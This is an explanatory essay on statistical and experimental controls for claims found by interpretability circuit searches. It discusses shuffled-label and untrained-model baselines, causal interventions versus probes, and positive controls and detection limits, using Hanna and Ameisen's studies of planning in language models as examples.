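A researcher claiming to have found a weak mechanism first needs to know what the same search finds where no such mechanism exists. One control is to search an untrained copy of the model, which also revealed the false positives in the study of BERT with random weights. Another is to keep the trained model but shuffle the correct answers among the prompts before the search. If the shuffled version yields a circuit that scores as well as the real one, the search is fitting noise. The scores need to be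 compared on fresh prompts, because a search over thousands of connections can fit almost any small set.

The claim should also hold under resampling, with the full search repeated on each resample. Rescoring a finished circuit on new prompts tests whether that circuit generalises, but not whether the search would have found it again.

An intervention then has to change the output in the predicted direction, and by more than a matched random intervention does. Hanna and Ameisen show why a probe can't replace this step. They asked models to continue a story with a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the model wrote it. The probes did well on some models, including Llama-3 8B. But when they replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

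The most important check on a claim of absence is a positive control, which shows that the method finds the mechanism in a model known to have it. The 14 billion parameter model was the positive control for "a" and "an". In a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", even that model chose "la" for no more than 60% of the words that need it, and changing the planning features had little effect. The researchers attributed this mainly to a lack of such features. But without a model that did the task well, they could not rule out that the features existed and the transcoders had missed them. They raise this possibility for the animal-counting task, where features for numbers above three were rare.

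Their experiment on rhyming couplets has a similar gap. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original line, then had the model complete each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so it did not seem to have chosen the earlier words of the new line to lead up to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is lacking.

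The evidence supports "strong" but not much more. If each figure comes from about 100 couplets, the number used to find the circuits, and the samples are independent, two equal underlying scores could appear to differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. The results for the two largest models also leaned slightly towards backward planning. Earlier work had found planning in couplets in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no Qwen model was known to plan whole lines, so it is unclear how large an effect this test would have detected.

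A positive control with a strong behaviour may also be too easy. A method that finds the name circuit in GPT-2 small at a mean logit difference of 3.56 could still miss it at 0.3. A researcher could weaken the behaviour in steps, for example by scaling down the output of the heads that copy the name, and repeat the search each time. The lowest logit difference at which the search still finds those heads is its detection limit in that model. A failed search in another model is weak evidence that behaviours below that limit are absent.
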